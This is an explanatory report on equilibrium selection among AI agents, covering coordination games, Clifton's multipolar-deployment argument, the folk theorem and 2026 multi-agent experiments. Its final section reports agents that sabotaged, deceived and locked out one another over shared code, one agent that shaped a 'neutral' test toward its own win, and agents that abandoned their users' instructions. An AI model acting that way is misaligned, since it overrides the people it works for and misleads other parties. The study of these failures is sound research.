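# Getting AI agents to the same good equilibrium: why it matters for safety and how it might be done

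## Games, equilibria and what coordination means

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions on behalf of someone else, its principal, who may be a person, a company or a state. When agents with different principals interact, how well each one does depends on what the others do, and their behaviour could often settle into more than one stable pattern, or equilibrium. In game theory, the equilibrium selection problem is the question of which one the players will follow. If two agents follow different equilibria, both can do badly even though each behaves sensibly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on failures that arise when several AI systems interact, calls this failure miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict and collusion.

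### Two agents, two formats

Suppose a shopper's agent tries to buy boots from an online shop's sales agent. The two agents can exchange offers and payment in either of two data formats, A and B. The sale goes through only if both use the same format, because otherwise neither can read the other's messages. The shopper and the shop do not care whether that format is A or B.

Online commerce has a real version of this problem. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart and pay without custom software for that merchant. Without a common standard, each assistant needs a separate connection to each shop, so ten assistants and a thousand shops need 10,000 connections. If they all support one standard, they need only 1,010. Rijo put adoption at just 26 sites in September 2026, and the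 protocol has rivals. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

In game theory, the two agents are called players. A strategy is a full rule for what a player does in every situation it may face; here the rule is simply "use A" or "use B". A player's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player's principal. If a sale is worth 1 to each side and a failed sale 0, the whole game fits in a table. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row, and the second is that of the player who picks the column.

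| | Shop uses A | Shop uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Shopper uses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Shopper uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of pure coordination. Among AI agents, it models the choice of data standards, such as message formats, units of measurement and the time zone of a deadline.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both agents using A is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both using B is another. The idea goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). In Nash's terms, one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. Nash proved that at least one exists whenever each player has finitely many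 actions, provided that players may use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. The proof links every set of strategies to all the sets that counter it, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set counters itself.

Nash's closing remark is that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria are worth the same to each player, but in other games they may not be. This matters more for coordination than his theorem does, because proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't show how good it is for each player.

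A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, such as going from a failed sale to a sale in either format. A welfare function is a rule that scores joint outcomes, for instance by adding up the payoffs or by taking only the lowest one. A good equilibrium is one that scores at or near the top on a welfare function, so the phrase has little meaning unless someone specifies the function and whose payoffs it includes.

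Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, applies the same vocabulary one level up, where the players are the principals and a move is deploying an agent of a particular design. In Clifton's ideal, the outcome is the best one under a welfare function that combines total benefit with fairness, and the agents are in equilibrium, so no principal has a reason to swap in a different agent.

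### Bach or Stravinsky

Matching gets harder when the principals prefer different matches. In Bach or Stravinsky, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957 as the "battle of the sexes", two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they hear their own favourite together, 2 if they hear the other's favourite together, and 0 if they go alone.

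| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose two departments share a budget that they can spend only if their agents name the same project. Each department prefers a different project, but would rather fund the other's choice than nothing.

Meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky are both equilibria, and moving from one to the other always lowers one player's payoff. In both, the payoffs add up to 5 and the worse-off player gets 2, so each of the two welfare functions above ranks them equally.

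In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. A player is willing to do this only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Let *q* be the probability that the column player picks Stravinsky, their favourite. The row player then expects 3(1 − *q*) from Bach and 2*q* from Stravinsky, which are equal when *q* = 3/5. By symmetry, the row player picks Bach, their own favourite, with probability 3/5.

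The players meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they meet 48% of the time. With probability 9/25 each sits alone at their own favourite, and with probability 4/25 each sits alone at the other's. The expected payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2 for each player, which is less than the 2 a player gets by giving way to someone who is certain to insist.

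Yet neither player can do better alone, because against an opponent who mixes in these proportions both concerts pay exactly 1.2. Two agents can thus be in equilibrium, in the full sense of Nash's definition, and still fail more often than they succeed. Nor is this equilibrium a mere curiosity. It is the only one of the three that treats the players alike, and so the only one open to two copies of the same program that have nothing to tell their roles apart. (A coin toss that both could see would get them 2.5 each on average.)

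### The Stag Hunt

Sometimes everyone agrees on which equilibrium is best, but the difficulty is trusting the others to play their part. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) takes up Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them could leave to chase a passing hare. With two hunters, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing.

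| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

With AI agents, the game represents safe practices that work only if both sides follow them. For example, agents from two companies might run a slow check for tampering on the messages they exchange. If the check works only when both agents run it, an agent that runs it alone is delayed but not protected.

The game has an equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is a Pareto improvement on every other equilibrium. But a hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from hunting stag and is certain to get 3 from hunting hare, so stag has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so assumes even odds, expects only 2 from hunting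 stag and hunts hare instead.

That makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both concepts, also gave a more general test for games with two players and two actions. Under this test, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare.

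Theorists have not settled which criterion should guide a rational player. Harsanyi and Selten favoured the stag in 1988, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Human behaviour does not settle the question either. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) reviews laboratory experiments in which stag hunting was the most common choice in the first round, but after repeated play some groups ended up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare.

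Coordination gets harder as the group grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but that a thousand could hardly do so. Suppose the stag hunt fails if a single person leaves, and people decide independently. With the payoffs above, a hunter in a party of ten needs to be about 97% sure that each of the others will stay. In a party of a thousand, the figure is 99.97%.

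### Chicken

In October 2026 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis, from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that such cars learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now also meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. According to a trade report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), parked cars lined both sides of the narrow street. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Tesla repeatedly backed up and came forward again, but the road stayed blocked. Cars from different companies have no channel for negotiating who goes first.

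With two cars, the game is a version of Chicken. If both go, they crash. If only one goes, it gets through first and the other follows a little later. If both yield, neither moves.

| | Go | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two equilibria without randomising are those in which one car goes and the other yields. So players coordinate when their strategies belong to the same equilibrium, even if their actions differ. As in Bach or Stravinsky, each player prefers the equilibrium in which it gets 2. Chicken also models standoffs with much more at stake, such as two agents that each threaten damaging retaliation unless the other backs down.

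This game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability 2/13. Both cars wait 72% of the time, they crash 2.4% of the time, and one lets the other through only 26% of the time. Each car's expected payoff is 0.15, whereas a car that reliably gives way to one that reliably goes gets 1.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can't settle who goes first, because the two equilibria in which no one randomises are mirror images and neither criterion ranks one above the other. The same is true of the two concerts in Bach or Stravinsky. Something outside the payoffs has to break the tie, such as a traffic rule or an option that happens to stand out. The Austin video shows that agents from different developers already meet in situations like this, but we can't tell from one clip how often it happens or how the three companies' software chose what to do.

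### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Many discussions of cooperation start from a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if they both cooperated. In a stag hunt, a player who became certain that the other would cooperate would do best to cooperate too. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that player would still do better by defecting, so getting the players to cooperate requires changing the payoffs, for instance through an enforceable penalty for defecting.

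Repetition can also change them. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, so the players expect 2.5 rounds in all. Skyrms compares two strategies. "Trigger" cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. "Foole", named after a character in Hobbes, always defects. Two Triggers each earn 2 a round, or 5 in total, and two Fooles each earn 1 a round, or 2.5 in total. When a Trigger meets a Foole, the Foole earns 3 in the first round and the Trigger 0. Both then earn 1 a round for the expected 1.5 further rounds, which brings the Foole's total to 4.5 and the Trigger's to 1.5.

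| | Trigger | Foole |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **Foole** | 4.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. Trigger is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to play it too. If the chance of another round falls below one half, cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Agents that interact repeatedly may therefore escape the Prisoner's Dilemma but still face a coordination problem.

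### Existence, arrival and staying put

These games separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a good equilibrium exists, which depends on the payoffs and available strategies. For a small game, anyone can read the answer from the payoff table. Of the five games, only the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma lacks a good equilibrium.

Whether the agents reach the good equilibrium depends on what each expects of the others, or on what their developers and training have built into them. Only these factors matter in the format game, where the sale can fail even though the shopper and the shop have exactly the same interests.

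Agents that reach an equilibrium may not stay there, because Nash's definition only requires that no player can gain by changing alone. Errors, a software update that alters many agents on the same day, or a shift in the payoffs can still move them away from it. In the Stag Hunt, the stag equilibrium is easier to upset than the hare equilibrium. In a large population of stag hunters who meet at random, hare hunting becomes the better choice for everyone once more than a quarter have switched to it, whereas in a population of hare hunters, stag hunting becomes the better choice only after more than three-quarters have switched.

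## Why a good equilibrium must be reached and not merely exist

A developer who wants an AI agent to cooperate with other companies' agents might design it to play its part in a good equilibrium. Clifton argued in April 2020 that this does not ensure safety if each developer does it separately, because several equilibria may be equally good and another developer may have built an agent for a different one. Clifton was considering a "multipolar" setting, in which several companies or states have powerful AI systems and none of them dominates.

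### Choosing an agent is a move in a game

In Clifton's model, all principals deploy one agent each at the same time, and the agents act for them from then on. Each agent tries to maximise its principal's reward, which Clifton assumes captures exactly what the principal values. This assumption is unrealistic, but Clifton makes it deliberately to separate coordination from alignment. Any failure in the model therefore occurs even though every agent pursues what its principal values.

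An agent here is a learning algorithm, written σ (sigma), that takes everything it has observed so far and returns the next action. For example, it might estimate from these observations how the world works, including how the other agents behave, and then choose the plan that would earn the most if the estimate were right. An agent that adapts to its partner is therefore still following the strategy its principal picked, because that strategy includes how to adapt.

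With two principals, let V₁(σ₁, σ₂) be the total reward that principal 1 can expect over time when the principals deploy σ₁ and σ₂, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. V₂ is the same for principal 2. The two agents form a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) for every alternative agent σ₁′, and

V₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) for every alternative agent σ₂′.

This is Nash's definition with whole agents in place of single actions. A welfare function assigns each pair of agents a score, such as the sum V₁ + V₂.

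Clifton's ideal has two guarantees. The welfare guarantee is that the deployed agents maximise a welfare function that all the principals accept, and the stability guarantee is that they form a learning equilibrium. Stability makes an agreement self-enforcing, since a principal that expects the others to keep to it has no reason to break it. Both guarantees are very demanding, so Clifton also offers weaker versions, in which the agents' behaviour is optimal and stable only according to their own models of the world, which could be wrong, or only in high-stakes encounters.

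Both guarantees apply to a set of agents as a whole. Suppose that (σ₁, σ₂) and (τ₁, τ₂) are both learning equilibria and both get the highest welfare score. If principal 1 deploys σ₁ and principal 2 deploys τ₂, each agent comes from an ideal pair, but neither guarantee covers how σ₁ and τ₂ will do together. Agreeing on the welfare function does not solve this problem, because both ideal pairs get the same score.

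### The folk theorem

Repeated games have a great many equilibria. The folk theorem, which *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes as a collection of theorems, applies when players repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about the future. In that case, any average payoffs that some sequence of joint actions would produce are also produced by some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure with everyone else trying to hold its payoff down.

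The proof constructs the equilibrium by having the players follow a sequence of actions that produces the chosen averages. If one player departs from it, the others switch to whatever hurts that player most, for long enough to cancel the gain. Nobody wants to trigger this punishment, so everybody follows the sequence.

In the earlier game of Chicken, a car gets 2 for going first, 1 for following, −10 if the cars crash, and 0 if both yield. A car can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2/13, or about 0.15, per round by going with probability 1/13, whatever the other car does. It cannot guarantee more, because the other car can limit it to that payoff by going with probability 2/13.

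Sufficiently patient agents can therefore sustain any achievable pair of averages above 0.15 in equilibrium. One agent can go in every round, for averages of 2 and 1, or in three rounds out of four, for 1.75 and 1.25. The agents can also take turns, for 1.5 each. But they can also both yield in two rounds out of every three and take turns in the remaining ones, which gives them only 0.5 each. They can sustain this wasteful pattern with the threat that if either agent breaks it, both will play the mixed equilibrium from then on and get 0.15 a round. Breaking the pattern would gain an agent at most 2 once and lower its average payoff afterwards, so a patient agent keeps to it.

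A good equilibrium usually exists for patient players. But Clifton concludes that playing a Nash equilibrium strategy isn't enough in a repeated game, because a player can do arbitrarily badly against someone playing a strategy from a different equilibrium.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out several limits to the theorem. Some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Where players do meet again, cooperation still needs enough patience and a large enough benefit, and a small change in conditions can determine whether it succeeds. They cite simulations by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As the conditions changed gradually, the set of players who could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

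### Two fair schedules and a crash

Two of the equilibria in repeated Chicken are equally fair and efficient. In the odd schedule, agent 1 goes on odd rounds and agent 2 goes on even rounds, and the even schedule swaps their turns. Each schedule gives both agents an average payoff of 1.5 per round. Neither needs threats to sustain it, because in every round the agent that yields would crash if it went, and the agent that goes would lose its payoff of 2 if it yielded.

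Now suppose that agent 1 plays its part of the odd schedule while agent 2 plays its part of the even schedule.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd** | Go | Go | −10 |
| **Even** | Yield | Yield | 0 |

The agents crash on every odd round and both yield on every even round. They average a payoff of −5, far below the 0.15 that either could have secured on its own. The folk theorem's lower bound on payoffs does not apply here because the two agents are not in equilibrium.

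Agents that learn from their crashes can keep crashing if they adjust in the same way. Suppose each agent switches to the other schedule whenever it crashes. After the crash in round 1, both plan to go on even rounds, so they crash in round 2. Both switch back and crash in round 3, and their average falls to −10. They would do better if only one of them switched, or if each tossed a coin to decide. So the agents also have to coordinate on a rule for recovering from a mismatch.

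Three months before the post, Clifton (2020) had made the same point about a single encounter in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton noted that players in Chicken can crash if they don't coordinate on which equilibrium to play, and warned that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the actors become more capable.

The post on multipolar deployment applies the argument to training, using the example of two teams that each train a population of agents to treat one another fairly. Each team stops once its population has reached an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a few newcomers playing differently could not displace, and the outcome scores well on some reasonable welfare function. Clifton expects the two populations to reach different equilibria, so that the results could be disastrous when agents from one interact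 with agents from the other.

The Chicken payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose one company's agents learn that the car on the right goes on odd rounds (the Right design), while another company's agents learn that the car on the left does (the Left design). The principals are then playing a small game themselves when they choose which design to deploy.

| | Company 2 deploys Right | Company 2 deploys Left |
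|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 deploys Right** | 1.5, 1.5 | −5, −5 |
| **Company 1 deploys Left** | −5, −5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This has the same structure as the choice between two data formats, with a heavier penalty for a mismatch. Two combinations of designs meet both of Clifton's guarantees, but the companies can still end up with −5.

Researchers already knew that an AI system trained with copies of itself can do badly with people, and one explanation was that people depart from equilibrium play. Clifton points out that agents can fail together even when each follows an equilibrium strategy perfectly.

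In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two copies of GPT-3.5 were fine-tuned to make way for emergency vehicles, one by moving right and the other by moving left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialised models. The experimenters chose the two conventions to clash, so the result doesn't measure how often agents will clash in practice.

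### What a safety test can show

A company that tests the Right design with copies of itself will measure an average of 1.5, and so will a company that tests Left. Neither test reveals the −5 that results when the two designs meet. Clifton concludes that evaluating an agent's behaviour in isolation is not enough, because whether the agent behaves safely depends on how the other agents work.

One exception is an agent that always yields. It never crashes, and its developer can prove this without knowing anything about other agents. But it gets 0 with a copy of itself, because neither ever moves, and only 0.5 with an agent that takes turns. In other situations, no action is safe with every partner. Even a car that stands still can be unsafe, because it may be blocking an ambulance.

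Simple software has already failed in a way that testing with copies would have missed. In a talk with the same title as the 2023 paper, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described two booksellers who let programs set their prices on Amazon. One program priced a book slightly below the competitor's price, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, and the book eventually cost around $24 million. The fault lay in the combination of the two programs. Two copies of the undercutting program would only have pushed the price slowly down. The programs were not playing any equilibrium, and the mistake did little harm.

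Recent studies of language models support the broader claim that a safety result can depend on the other agents involved. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) evaluated how well models persuade, deceive and coerce one another, and found that these capabilities vary with which models are paired. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) examines systems in which agents act one after another. With a small Llama model, reordering the agents changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. The paper argues that evaluators should report how results vary across orderings, because no single score describes such a system.

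*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks where business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams got better business results but followed the guidelines less closely. None of these three studies isolates equilibrium selection. For example, the agents in the teams worked on the same project, and reordering agents changes what each one knows when it acts. But the studies show that an agent's good behaviour in one arrangement does not necessarily carry over to another.

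Testing every combination would take a lot of work. If ten companies each have three agents in use, there are 435 pairs of different agents and 4,060 groups of three, and an update to any agent can make earlier results out of date. Companies would also have to give one another access to their agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commercial secrecy could hinder this, and suggests that governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

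Ordinary training also does not prepare agents for these encounters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that developers do not currently train agents based on language models for strategic interaction with competing or adversarial agents. Multi-agent learning researchers have made progress on methods for cooperation, but nobody has yet applied these to the most advanced systems.

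### A game whose only equilibrium is bad

Better equilibrium selection cannot help if a game has no good equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with two agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. The agents care about it too, but each also has a slight incentive to provide the worse part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its part is worse or plus 2 if the two parts are equal.

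At the four lowest levels, the payoffs look like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **1** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 |
| **3** | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers the quality of the service by 1 but raises its bonus by 2, so it gets 10. The best reply to 6 is 5, the best reply to 5 is 4, and so on down to 0, where neither agent can gain by changing its choice. The only equilibrium therefore has the worst possible service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the agent's own payoff, would end up there.

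The bonus can be much smaller than 4 on a scale of 7, which hardly looks like near-perfect alignment. In a version from Conitzer's slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, quality runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and the bonus is 22. The bonus only has to be more than twice the step, so with fine enough steps, agents whose goals differ from ours by almost nothing still end up at 0.

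In the quality game, testing an agent against copies of itself would reveal the problem immediately, because two copies have the same incentive to undercut each other as two strangers do. The mismatched schedules appear only when agents of different designs interact. The remedies also differ, because in the quality game someone has to change the payoffs or the available strategies.

But changing the game can create a selection problem. Suppose a regulator imposes a 2-point fine on the agent that provides the lower quality. An agent that drops from 7 to 6 now gets 8 instead of 10, so it does better to stay at 7, and both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. Matching at any other level is also an equilibrium, because an agent that raises its quality alone still loses its bonus. The game now has eight equilibria, with payoffs ranging from 2 to 9 points per agent.

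Repeating the quality game also makes good outcomes possible, but Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Suppose that in one equilibrium agent 1 always provides 6 and agent 2 always provides 7, for payoffs of 10 and 6, and both provide 0 forever if either breaks the pattern. In another, the roles are reversed. If each agent follows the equilibrium that favours it, both provide 6 in the first round. Each then takes the other to have broken the pattern and carries out the threat that was meant to keep the equilibrium stable, so both get 2 a round from then on.

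### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, framed the problem differently in the comments on Clifton's post, and *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies* preserves much of the exchange. Shah saw the basic difficulty this way: an agent's best action depends on who its partner is, but the agent may not know this and can do very badly if it guesses wrong. Clifton agreed, but added that developers can address this by coordinating on the features of their agents that matter for the game. Shah replied that developers who could coordinate that well would just deploy one agent instead of two.

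Clifton had already partly answered this by noting that the principals generally have different goals, even if they agree on a welfare function, and that punishments would enforce the equilibrium. Shah then explained that the agents would need to punish because otherwise a principal could build an agent that pursues only that principal's goals, and Clifton agreed. A single joint system would remove the need for enforcement, but the post had already noted that rivals may well not build one, so it looked for solutions that need less cooperation. Another commenter gave two reasons to prefer many agents even where a single system is possible: there is no single point of failure, and power is less concentrated. The commenter also thought developers might be able to agree on a few general rules even if they could not settle every possible encounter.

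Shah also doubted that agents that punish one another maximise welfare, and suspected that for some welfare functions no equilibrium does. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, since mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff but isn't an equilibrium. In a repeated game with patient players, threats of punishment can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone keeps to the same equilibrium.

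Shah is right that equilibrium selection is one case of not knowing one's partner, and that it can help a lot if even one agent knows the other. If agent 2 knows agent 1's schedule and fits in with it, both get 1.5. But if each knows and fits in with the other's schedule, they swap schedules and crash again. An agent therefore needs to know how its partner will respond to having its schedule known. Michael Dennis, another participant, pointed out that game theorists can model such beliefs about beliefs without contradiction if the agents consider the same set of possibilities. Clifton observed that the standard approach also gives the agents the same starting probabilities, which developers would also have to agree on.

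Someone who sees the problem as an unknown partner will try to build agents that cope with many kinds of partner, while someone who sees it as a choice among several equilibria will ask developers to settle on one in advance. Developers who expect to reach agreement with some rivals but not others have reason to do both.

Other discussions in the same collection are about whether the problem will be solved without deliberate effort. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, expected AI systems to coordinate easily because they would be very similar. Clifton thought similarity probably reduces the risk, but was unsure how much. The driving experiment gives some reason for caution, because both drivers came from the same base model and a little fine-tuning was enough to set them at odds.

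Carl Shulman argued that an AI system powerful enough to take over decisions about war should also be able to forecast a disastrous bargaining failure and warn its principals. Clifton answered that leaders who see their systems do well in many other areas might wrongly assume that the systems are competent in this one. If Shulman is right about forecasting, a warning would let a principal keep its agent out of a dangerous encounter, but it would not show the agents which equilibrium to play.

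### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals align.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want the agents to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same, or nearly | Yes | Two cars make way for an ambulance in incompatible ways |
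| **Conflict** | Partly different | Yes | Agents that share a lake take too many fish |
| **Collusion** | The same or partly different | No | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

Conflict, in the broad sense used here, occurs whenever agents with partly different goals reach an outcome when another possible outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.

Failures of equilibrium selection can fall into either of the first two rows. Hammond and colleagues list incompatible strategies as a form of miscoordination, but also name multiple equilibria as a possible cause of conflict. By their definitions, two agents that choose different formats in the format game have miscoordinated, while two agents that each insist on their own favourite in Bach or Stravinsky are in conflict. In this report, both cases count as miscoordination because the agents follow strategies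 from different equilibria. The quality game is also a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition, but its agents are in equilibrium and better selection would not help them. Knowing that a failure is a conflict is therefore not enough to tell a developer how to prevent it.

The classification also affects what to expect as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues think more capable agents will tend to overcome miscoordination, because when agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. They make exceptions for cases where communication is too slow, too costly or would breach privacy. They don't expect the same of conflict, which could get worse as agents improve. An announcement would settle the choice between the odd and even schedules, which the agents like equally well, but in Bach or Stravinsky each agent would want to be the one making the announcement.

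Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to describe agents as selecting among equilibria, or to assume that the right one can always be identified. Their argument does not depend on either assumption, because it applies wherever several outcomes are possible and the parties can fail to reach the same one.

### What to require of a set of agents

A safety requirement that applies to one agent at a time cannot rule out a mismatch. For example, the requirement "the agent must play a fair equilibrium" would allow both Right and Left. An adequate requirement must cover a named set of agents and a stated class of situations. Whenever those agents meet in such a situation, their strategies must belong to the same equilibrium, and that equilibrium must score at least a stated amount on a welfare function that specifies whose payoffs count.

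The requirement must also specify how the agents select the equilibrium, using only information that all of them have. The rule "the car on the right goes on odd rounds" works if both cars can tell which of them is on the right and both count rounds from the same start. The agents also need a fallback for when a partner is outside the set or shows signs of following a different rule. In Chicken, the fallback could be to yield. If a developer changes how an agent selects the equilibrium, the set has changed and the old assurance no longer covers it.

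Clifton's options differ in how much of this the principals decide together. They could build a single agent, or agree on the complete design of each agent. Or they could agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and forming common beliefs in encounters that might escalate into destructive conflict. This last option requires the least cooperation, but it doesn't cover everyday encounters and depends on the agents recognising a dangerous encounter when it comes.

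Agents must also reach a good equilibrium in situations they rarely meet and so have little chance to learn from. In a later comment, Clifton suggested that the people overseeing different AI systems could train them together in simulations of such encounters, even after deployment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the same discussion, agreed this was possible but doubted it would happen without special effort, because rivals would be suspicious of each other's proposals.

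## What happens when current AI agents are left to coordinate

In 2026, several research groups gave advanced AI agents a common task or resource and few rules for sharing it. The agents often did badly. Some failed to match each other's choices when they needed to, like a shopper and a shop that use different data formats. Others needed to spread out but made the same choice, like two cars that both go in Chicken. In large groups, many agents did nothing, and none took on the job of setting priorities. Only some of these are failures of equilibrium selection. In other cases an agent missed a message or did not act on what it knew, and agreeing on an equilibrium would not have helped.

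### Two "natural" conventions

The clearest mismatch comes from a guessing game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). One language model plays Alice, who sees either a cat or a dog, and another plays Bob, who has to guess which it is. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains half a point if he declines to guess.

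The light could mean "on for cat" or "on for dog", and either convention earns the full 10 points if both players use it. If each player picks a convention by tossing a coin, they match half the time and average 0 points. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, and is also an equilibrium as long as Bob doesn't guess when he sees only the light.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither convention was inherently better and then chose "on for cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on for dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini always used the same convention, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. Testing it only with copies would not have revealed its failure to coordinate with GPT-5.2.

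Stronger models were not reliably better at this game. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall and declined to guess from the light, which is the best policy for players who have agreed on nothing. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. In that case, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw. A light that is always on carries no information, so GPT-5.2 failed to understand the game, a simpler fault than picking the wrong convention. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

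### Three agents, one program

In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents shared one program, and each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. In each run, all three agents used the same Claude model. Each worked on its own computer, and the program was on a fourth. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

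The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage and deception. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, or with the agents still fighting when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. But agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

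Whether this is a failure of equilibrium selection depends on what each agent counts as success. If each would rather see the program finished in another language than fight over it forever, the game is Bach or Stravinsky with three players. Agreeing on any one of the languages is an equilibrium, and the fight is a mismatch in which each agent holds out for its own. But an agent that takes its instructions literally gains nothing if another language wins, so it has no reason to yield. Anthropic suggests that agents may read instructions too literally, and points out that a request to buy shoes carries unstated limits on size and budget. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained the conflict, removed their hostile code and asked a human to intervene, which returned the decision to people who could say what they wanted.

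In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by comparing how well the program performed in each language and letting the winner take over the code. The Rust agent proposed an objective, measurable test while reasoning that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

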